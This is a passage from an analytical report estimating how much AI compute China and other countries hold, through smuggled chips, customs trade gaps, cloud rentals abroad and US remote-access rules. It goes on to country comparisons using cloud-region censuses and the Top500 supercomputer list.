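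The combined interval is narrower than the resale route's and starts higher than either route's. A simplified example shows why. Suppose each route could give only 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, with equal probability, and the two were independent. There would be nine equally likely pairs, with these averages:

| Average of the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 |
| 400,000 | 2 |
| 600,000 | 1 |
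| 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1,200,000 | 2 |
| 1,800,000 | 1 |

Each extreme now has a probability of one in nine instead of one in three. The median has risen from 600,000 to 1 million because high values lie much further from the middle than low ones, so averaging one of each gives a result well above the middle.

The real increase is smaller. A weighted average of the two medians, with more weight on diversion, would be below 615,000 H100e. The published median is 660,000, so the way the analysts combined the routes added at least 45,000.

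The narrower interval is harder to defend because it depends on the two routes having largely independent errors, but five of the smaller cases are used as evidence for both. The Financial Times's $1 billion of sales may also include some of the servers in the Supermicro case, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how many. A more cautious method would pick one route at random for each draw. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the top of the interval between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

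Epoch AI also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. Its interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, so "very likely" would be more accurate.

### Three estimates that share their inputs

Grunewald and Fist published an estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk later made one for 2025. The table compares them with Epoch AI's figures for the same years. All figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI worked out the 2024 figure in H100e and the combined number of chips in the earlier estimates.

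| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (Grunewald and Fist) | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

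Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more H100e, because it assumes that smugglers brought in more powerful chips. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between Blackwell chips and older ones, or an average of 1.71 H100e per chip, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.44. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 168,000 H100e higher, with about 92,000 of the difference due to counting more chips and 76,000 due to assuming faster ones.

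The 452,000 in the bottom row is also a little too high, given the estimates it is based on. ChinaTalk took the CNAS median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and counted each as one H100e. But the CNAS model assumed that about a third were A100s, which are worth only 0.32 H100e each. Using 103,000 H100e for 2024 would lower the total to about 415,000.

The three results share inputs, so they do not independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged and built a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale-based estimate uses the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and their volumes. All three relied on much of the same newspaper reporting. Only the list of diversion cases is substantially new, and news of its largest case, the Supermicro indictment, also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

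Some of the shared assumptions could make all the estimates too high. Grunewald and Fist warn that they probably underestimated the difficulties of large-scale smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed. But their record suggests that estimates can also be too low. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024, and their later median for that year was eleven times as high. They also thought cloud companies abroad were much less likely than small sellers to be a major source, but Megaspeed, a cloud company, now accounts for 39% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

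A smuggled chip may also be less useful to its owner than a legally bought chip with the same H100e value. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and it isn't clear how well other engineers could maintain one. Some chips also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia.

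All these figures stop at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate, it would have added another 440,000 H100e by the end of November 2026. The real figure could be much lower because investigators have disrupted several large operations, or higher because a similar number of newer, faster chips would provide more computing power. On 16 November, the US began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, too late to affect the figure much.

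### Comparing both sides' trade records

Customs statistics are a way to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or journalists. When a company ships a server from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import of about the same value. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

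Smuggling could produce this pattern because an exporter has more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025, while China allows their sale. Malaysian officials have caught falsely described shipments, which would not have appeared in the export figures for servers. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another case in October. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but neither article mentions China when describing the route.

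The most important innocent explanation for the gap is that the two countries may record the same shipment under different trading partners. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their expected destination. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who then sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The shipment then adds to the gap even though nobody lied.

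This could involve many servers, because Malaysia makes them on a large scale. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new factory capacity in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 racks a month, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks there since 2023. Many of those servers contain ordinary processors or chips that China can legally buy.

The two customs agencies may also classify the same equipment differently, for example one as complete servers and the other as computer parts. They can also record shipments near the start or end of the period in different years. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Even if those costs added 10% to the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded, they would explain only $60 million of the gap.

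Two more comparisons would help separate these causes. If Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are too small to account for the missing $3.2 billion, indirect trade can't be the main explanation. If the gap was just as large relative to trade before the United States restricted AI chips, smuggling probably isn't the main explanation.

Direct evidence confirms the route but involves far smaller amounts. Around the start of December 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments in trade data from 2023 to 2025 that were diverted to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India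 and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian records. In Chinese government records covering about six months, C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought another 56 restricted chips. Its figures are minimums because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

If the whole $3.2 billion consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. The low figure uses the prices implied by the Financial Times's report on the Chinese market, and the high one uses those in the Megaspeed case. This range is between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median of 660,000, which is plausible for one route among several. But Megaspeed's data centres are also in Malaysia, so the trade gap may include the same missing chips, and adding it to Epoch AI's median could count them twice.

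## Estimating compute rented from abroad

Sales accounts and customs records can show who owns a chip and where it is, but not who uses it. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, uses a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that belongs to the American cloud company Oracle. Counting chips by owner or by location would not assign that cluster to China.

Until recently, American law gave cloud companies and officials little reason to keep better records of foreign rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies therefore needed no licence to serve Chinese customers, so officials had no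 applications to count. As of June 2026, cloud providers also had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government, according to CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026). ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

Chinese firms have good reasons to rent. Since November 2023 they have needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips anywhere in the world, as BIS confirmed in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Officials reportedly limited H200 licences to 75,000 chips per customer. In May 2026 renting had no such limit, and firms could also rent the faster Blackwells, as King pointed out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026).

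### Between 670,000 and 9 million

King tried to find the most that Chinese companies could be renting and the least that they probably were. The upper bound starts with Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied, then removes those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
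| Remove firms that don't rent out chips, and sales to China | 16 million |
| Remove capacity that American AI labs use | 11 million |
| Remove part of the "Other" category, Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The first deduction looks too large. By Epoch AI's ownership estimates, China had legally bought about 0.4 million H100e of American chips, xAI owned about 0.55 million, and Meta owned very roughly 1.5 million. These add up to about 2.5 million, but King removed 4 million. King's list of the remaining owners also leaves out Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies. If some of Amazon's chips dropped out of the calculation, the upper bound should be higher.

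The second deduction, of 5 million, is easier to check. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic a little over 1 million. Together they were using about 3 million. King also included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, which is reasonable because a chip sold in December can take three to six months to test and put into service. Both companies were growing quickly, so the later cutoff could explain much of the difference between 3 and 5 million. Deducting only 3 million would have raised the upper bound to about 11 million.

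The upper bound of 9 million is far above any plausible estimate of Chinese use, because it includes chips that Google and Microsoft use for their own products and chips that customers outside China rent. It is also out of date, because the world's stock roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026. If 45% of the stock were still available to rent, the upper bound would now be about 19 million.

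King's lower bound of about 670,000 H100e comes from journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. King thinks the real figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. But it isn't a strict minimum, because news stories often describe clusters that are still under construction. King writes, for example, that China "is renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount in Malaysia. Adding up such deals can overstate how much compute Chinese companies were using at any one time, though missing unreported deals makes the total lower.

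IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, repeats King's calculation that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by about 60%. That implies a starting point of 1.1 million H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for the chips Chinese companies own. But ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, which also includes smuggled chips, is 1.8 million, so the same rentals would add only 37%.

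### Deals with known chip counts

Few of the reported deals include a chip count, but the three below do. The lower H100e figure uses the B200's rating in an ordinary server, and the higher one uses its rating in a 72-chip rack.

| Customer | Supplier or location | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Cloud operator in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000–91,000 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,000–38,000 |
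| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,200–5,800 |

Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that ByteDance planned to use the cluster, supplied by Aolani Cloud, for research and development, and that Nvidia said the arrangement was legal. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes the deal as one of several ways ByteDance was trying to get more computing power. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the other two cases, Tencent and INF Tech. Tencent agreed its $1.2 billion deal in December 2025. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was training AI systems for finance and science.

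The three deals total 121,000 to 135,000 H100e, about a fifth of King's lower bound. The rest must come from arrangements whose size is less certain.

When a deal has a price but no chip count, an analyst can divide the annual spending by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

**rented H100e = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Epoch AI tested this method on OpenAI, which reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The result was 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI had calculated from OpenAI's electricity figures.

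The method works less well for a single contract. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour in 2024. At that price, Tencent's $1.2 billion would rent 35,000 H100e for two years, which matches the reported number of chips. The same money would also rent 70,000 for one year or 14,000 for five, so an estimate made without knowing the contract's length could be wrong by a factor of several. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, so assuming a one-year contract would often give far too high a figure.

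Megaspeed, the Singapore company that appears in the smuggling estimates, also sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. If the roughly 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites are as fast on average as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, more than the three deals combined. The share that Chinese customers were renting is unknown.

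Chinese companies are also building data centres abroad themselves. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. These data centres are a poor measure of Chinese access to computing power, because a Chinese operator in Malaysia may have Malaysian customers.

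### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk estimated Chinese rentals with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each known project a range of possible sizes, adds them up and then allows for projects that nobody has found:

**rented compute = total for known projects × multiplier for undiscovered ones**

The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor is the largest source of uncertainty among the known projects. Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia also have wide ranges, while INF Tech's is narrow because its chip count is public. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk based its ranges on tender documents and other reports. The median result was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This median is higher than each of ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production.

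The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in smuggling estimates. If King's 670,000 H100e is everything that journalists and analysts have found, ChinaTalk's median implies a multiplier of about 1.5, meaning that they have found 65% of Chinese rentals. If they had found only 25%, the rate Epoch AI assumed for smuggling, the total would be 2.7 million H100e. The higher rate is plausible because renting was legal and large data centres are hard to hide. But small contracts with neoclouds could easily go unnoticed. ChinaTalk, which has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, calls these contracts the least understood part of the problem.

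ChinaTalk's range for remote access is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", but the upper end of its range is only three times the lower end, compared with seven times for its smuggling estimate.

King points out that ChinaTalk's median is similar to the lower bound of 670,000. The similarity is weak confirmation, because both estimates draw on press coverage of many of the same projects.

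Estimating rentals from demand is a more independent method. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated that China's AI industry needs about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves 1 million, almost exactly the simulation's median. However, small errors in the demand estimate have a large effect on the rental estimate. If demand were 20% lower, rentals would be about 400,000 H100e, and if it were 20% higher, they would be about 1.5 million.

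### Whether distance makes rented chips less useful

ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader replied that latency shouldn't prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle.

Latency matters little when training a model on rented chips abroad, because the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same cluster. A customer in China only has to send the training data, issue occasional commands and collect the finished model. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in 13 hours. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 13 minutes to send back.

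Distance matters little for most inference too. A signal takes roughly 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Singapore and back through optical fibre, and a little more in practice because cables don't run straight. A chatbot user would wait that much longer for the answer to begin, but the words could then arrive in a steady stream.

Chinese companies' behaviour also contradicts the claim. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. TechSpot reports that a data-centre executive in Singapore told reporters that going offshore was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking American rules.

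Training one model across distant sites is hard because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly, and links between countries are much slower than links inside a building. The million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate are spread over many sites and customers, so no Chinese developer could use them all to train one model. The largest single cluster is a better guide to the largest possible training run than the total.

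By that measure, some rented clusters are small. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is 16 times as large. At 40% of peak speed, it could complete about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, eight times as many as the 10,000 H100s in the opening example could.

Data-export rules probably restrict some uses more than others. A developer can copy public web pages to Malaysia, but may not be able to send conversations with users in China. Chips rented abroad would then be harder to use for improving a model with those conversations, or for answering users in China, than for the first and largest stage of training. The reader gave no examples of companies the rules had stopped, so it is hard to know how much rented capacity they affect. For now, it makes sense to count rented chips in full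 when estimating how much China can train, but not when estimating how many people in China it can serve.

### Replacing the guess with customer records

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents, even if they don't always know who is behind the account. Analysts could count Chinese rentals directly if providers had to verify their customers and report the large ones.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, similar to banks' "know your customer" checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed such checks, but providers still had no binding duty to run them in June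 2026. The 2024 proposal would also have missed a Malaysian or Japanese company that buys its own Nvidia chips and rents them out, unless it also resold an American provider's services.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving BIS clear authority over rented computing, allowing it to require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish companies that break the rules. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. As of mid-November 2026, House passage was still the latest step Tang reported for the current bill.

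The Senate text covers only customers who rent the underlying machines. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could avoid this by training its model on a managed service, where the provider runs the machines. The House text is so broad that it seems to cover ordinary online software too, and it might let BIS control access to American AI models. Neither text would produce a count by itself, because BIS would first have to write rules under it.

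A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). These reports would reveal little about how much compute Chinese customers rent in total, since most of their rentals have been legal and open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used its existing power over chip exports to regulate remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already serving such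 companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is a low threshold:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s**

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells exceed the limit about sevenfold, and ByteDance's planned cluster exceeds it more than a hundredfold. Data centres networked to work as one count together towards the limit. To hide 670,000 H100e by keeping each site below it, Chinese customers would need nearly 900 separate sites.

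Licence applications could therefore give American officials their first systematic record of large Chinese rentals abroad, but the record would have gaps. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which could be a large exemption for ByteDance. It also covers only overseas data centres, so Chinese companies could still rent chips inside the United States without a licence. The public may learn nothing from the record. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much computing power the rule would affect.

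Supporters of these controls argue that banning the sale of a chip makes no sense if the same customer can rent it. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the House bill, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would close loopholes China had exploited "for years". Supporters also think that Chinese firms would value licences for physical chips more if they couldn't rent better ones, which would strengthen Washington's position in trade talks.

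Tan sets out the case against controls on rented compute. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, or speed up its efforts to make its own chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese hardware to avoid the paperwork. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips, so most of the checking would fall to cloud companies, and customers can hide behind shell companies or split their work among several providers. The United States would also lose intelligence that it can legally collect about foreign customers from American cloud providers.

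Most of these objections are to restricting rentals and apply less to recording them. ChinaTalk argues that the government should see who is renting even if it doesn't stop them. A ban could make the estimate worse, because customers who now rent openly would have a reason to hide it. Reporting without a ban would give them less reason to hide, but providers would still bear the cost of checking their customers, and some Chinese companies would probably hide anyway for fear that restrictions would follow.

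## Counting cloud regions and listed supercomputers by country

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Alibaba publish where their services are hosted and which chips customers can rent there. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), a working paper for the OECD by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, uses this information to compare countries. The method covers more countries than any other, including many that have no AI chip factories, no chip-smuggling cases and no separate figure in Nvidia's accounts. But it sorts countries into groups and doesn't estimate how much compute each has.

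### How the cloud count works

A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that a provider offers under one place name, such as Frankfurt or Seoul. The count has four steps:

1. Choose the main public cloud providers, meaning those that rent to anyone. The method covers nine, which receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*.
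2. List all their regions, using their websites and customer interfaces, and assign each region to a country.
3. Record which AI chips customers can choose in each region.
4. Sort the countries into those with chips suitable for training, those with chips suitable only for inference, and those with neither.

Three of the researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, first tried this in October 2023 for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They checked six providers for five Nvidia chips: the H100, the A100, the older V100, and the A800 and H800 made for China. They left out Google's TPUs and other custom chips for practical reasons.

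Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), covering Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The 2025 column below comes from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | October 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
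| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| – in the EU | 9 | 27 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| – suitable for training | 17 | 24 |
| – suitable only for inference | 13 | 9 |

For 2023, the training row counts countries with at least one region offering A100s or H100s. The EU figure adds up the individual countries, although the paper's own subtotal is 11. By coincidence, the OECD's summary also mentions 101 regions, but that figure counts all regions in OECD countries, with or without AI chips.

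The two columns don't measure growth reliably because the researchers changed what they counted. The EU's total tripled partly because the researchers added three European providers. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, yet in 2025 Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in the census. Either the providers had withdrawn the old chips or the researchers had stopped counting them.

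### South Korea as an example

In October 2023, the six providers had five regions in South Korea. One offered A100s, three offered V100s, one had no AI chips, and none offered H100s. The single region with A100s put South Korea in what the researchers call the "Compute North", the group of countries with hardware suitable for training. If the provider had withdrawn those A100s, the country would have dropped to the "Compute South", where the chips are better suited to inference.

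The OECD's live data page now uses a finer unit, the availability zone. A region contains one or more zones, and each zone may contain several data centres. Software regularly queries seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It puts each chip into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | A100, H100, B300, recent TPUs, Trainium2 |
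| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 | Inference | T4, Amazon's Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Tesla P100, Tesla M60 |

Fine-tuning means adapting an existing model with further training. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, and the page gives the share of a country's zones in each tier. If each of South Korea's 2023 regions had been one zone, 20% of the country's zones would have been in tier 1, 60% in tier 2, and 20% would have had no AI chips.

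These shares can mislead because they depend on how many regions a country has in total. In 2023, Israel's only region offered A100s, so its share was 100%. The United States had more compute, but its share was 67% because 18 of its 27 regions offered A100s. The tiers are also broad. Tier 1 includes both the A100 and the B200, although the B200 does seven times as many 8-bit operations per second.

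### What a region count leaves out

The biggest gap in a count of cloud regions is the number of chips in each one. A region with 50 A100s counts the same as a region with 50,000. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and none would give figures or say where to find them. The experts generally agreed, though, that American regions probably have more chips of a given type than foreign regions offering the same type. If so, the count understates the American lead.

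Counting cloud regions also leaves out chips that companies keep for themselves, which is a serious problem when measuring China's computing power. The 2023 census found no A800s or H800s in any region, although Chinese customers had bought more than 150,000 of them since late 2022. The OECD's current list of chips found in the cloud doesn't include any Huawei Ascends or the H20, of which China bought about 1.46 million. The Ascends are missing at least partly because the OECD hasn't yet added Huawei's cloud.

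China's count of regions with AI chips fell from 27 to 22 over roughly the period when it was buying those H20s. Smuggled chips are unlikely to appear in the count either. One expert argued that they would go into private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly offered them could lose its legal supply from Nvidia.

The counts also leave out many smaller cloud companies. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, examined 19 alternative providers with current or planned AI services in Europe, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Scaleway. Only three of the 19 were in the 2025 census, and only Exoscale is on the OECD's live page.

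A region count also doesn't measure who can use the chips. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that you can't tell the price of a region's AI chips from the fact that the region exists. So the count covers only part of located compute and is a poor guide to accessible compute.

A count of cloud regions can still be the best evidence available for a small country. Nvidia publishes no sales figure for South Africa, for example, but anyone can check which chips the cloud companies offer there. The check takes little effort, and analysts can repeat it for every country under the same rules. It is also useful when it finds nothing. If none of the large providers offers an AI chip in a country, its developers must mostly rent abroad, use a smaller local provider or buy their own hardware. In 2025 that was the case in every African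 country except South Africa.

### Dependence on foreign providers

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "compute sovereignty": having data centres on a country's territory, having domestic companies own them, and having domestic companies supply the chips. In the census, South Korea in 2023 had only the first kind. The census could not have found Korean-owned data centres, because it covered six American and Chinese providers and left out Korean cloud companies such as Naver.

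If sovereignty requires both local data centres and domestic owners, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity elsewhere. They also note that a country that attracts foreign data centres gets a more secure supply of compute but has to provide the land, water and electricity.

A separate dataset suggests that foreign ownership is common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity because it includes spending on land and buildings. Ownership matters legally because the American government can regulate an American company's data centre in Seoul through the company as well as through controls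 on the chips.

### The Top500 list

Before anyone counted cloud regions, researchers often compared countries using the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Operators enter their machines by running High Performance Linpack, which measures how quickly a computer solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Adding up the results by country gives a national total.

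Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, did this for 56 countries. They measured inequality between countries with the mean log deviation:

**mean log deviation = average over countries of ln(mean capacity ÷ the country's capacity)**

The result is zero if all countries have the same capacity, and it rises as capacity becomes more concentrated. The formula can't include a country with no listed machine, because it would divide by zero. Bianchini and colleagues found that the number of countries with a listed machine had grown over the years, but that a few countries still had most of the capacity. Countries with more cumulative capacity since 1995 published more papers that used AI and supercomputers and were both novel and highly cited.

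A cumulative total includes machines that operators switched off long ago, so it doesn't measure the computing power a country has now, though it may suit a study of 30 years of science. The World Bank has used the list to compare income groups. It found that middle-income countries other than China and India had 3% of the systems and 1% of the capacity, but 48% of the world's people.

The Top500 list is much less useful for measuring AI computing power. Bianchini and colleagues turned to a dataset of AI clusters, in which the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China had about 15%. The United States had 163 of the 500 systems (33%) on the November 2026 Top500, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

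One reason is the 64-bit test. AI rarely needs 64-bit numbers, and chip designers have been giving up speed on them to make room for faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 peaks at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the newer B300 manages only about 1.3 trillion. A cluster of 2,000 B300s counts as about 4,500 H100e, yet its 64-bit peak would be 2.6 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That is too slow for the November list, whose slowest machine achieved 2.857 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *The Most Boring TOP500 in History* (2026), a Russian report.

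The other reason is that entry is voluntary, and most large cloud companies don't submit their machines. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is a rare exception. ServerNews's figure for the combined speed of all 500 machines, 19.57 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), gives a rough idea of how much the list leaves out. About 290,000 H100s running at their 64-bit peak would match that speed, or 490,000 running at 60% of it. Even the higher number is only about 1% of the roughly 42 million H100e that chip companies had sold by September 2026.

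China shows how badly voluntary entry can distort a national total. *Compute North vs. Compute South* cites OECD figures from 2023 in which China had 32% of the listed supercomputers, more than any other country. China stopped submitting machines that year, after several rounds of American export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Its older entries then dropped off the list as faster machines from other countries joined. China had 30 systems by June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18, or 3.6%, by November, even though Chinese companies were buying and making millions of AI chips over the same years.

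The list can also mislead in the other direction. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen entered the supercomputer LineShine, which debuted in first place at 2.198 exaflops. It accounts for 11% of the list's combined speed, so a researcher adding up the results would find a big jump in Chinese capacity because one operator chose to enter.

LineShine, however, uses only ordinary processors, of Chinese design, and isn't an AI machine (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). On the 64-bit test it beat El Capitan, an American nuclear-weapons computer, by 22%. On a second test, which allows shorter numbers and is closer to AI work, El Capitan was more than twice as fast, at 16.7 exaflops against 7.92. About 11,000 H100s could match LineShine's score on the second test if they ran at the 16-bit speed that SemiAnalysis measured. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would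 have at least seven times the computing power of those H100s. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the hyperscalers entered their systems.

The list is more useful as a catalogue of public machines, because its entries usually name the chips inside. South Korea's national supercomputing centre entered its HANGANG machine in November 2026. HANGANG achieved 342.6 petaflops with Nvidia's GH200, which combines an H100-class chip with an ordinary processor. If it ran at 60% of peak speed, it would have about 8,500 of these chips, equivalent to about 8,500 H100e. A count of cloud regions would not include them.

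Some operators publish their chip counts, which makes this calculation unnecessary. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, so it counts as 6,128 H100e. They warn that a machine's place in a ranking doesn't show that it is suitable for training models or open to outside researchers. For a country whose main AI hardware is in public laboratories, adding up such machines gives a minimum for the compute located in the country, but private clusters could be many times larger.

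## Turning electrical power into a chip count

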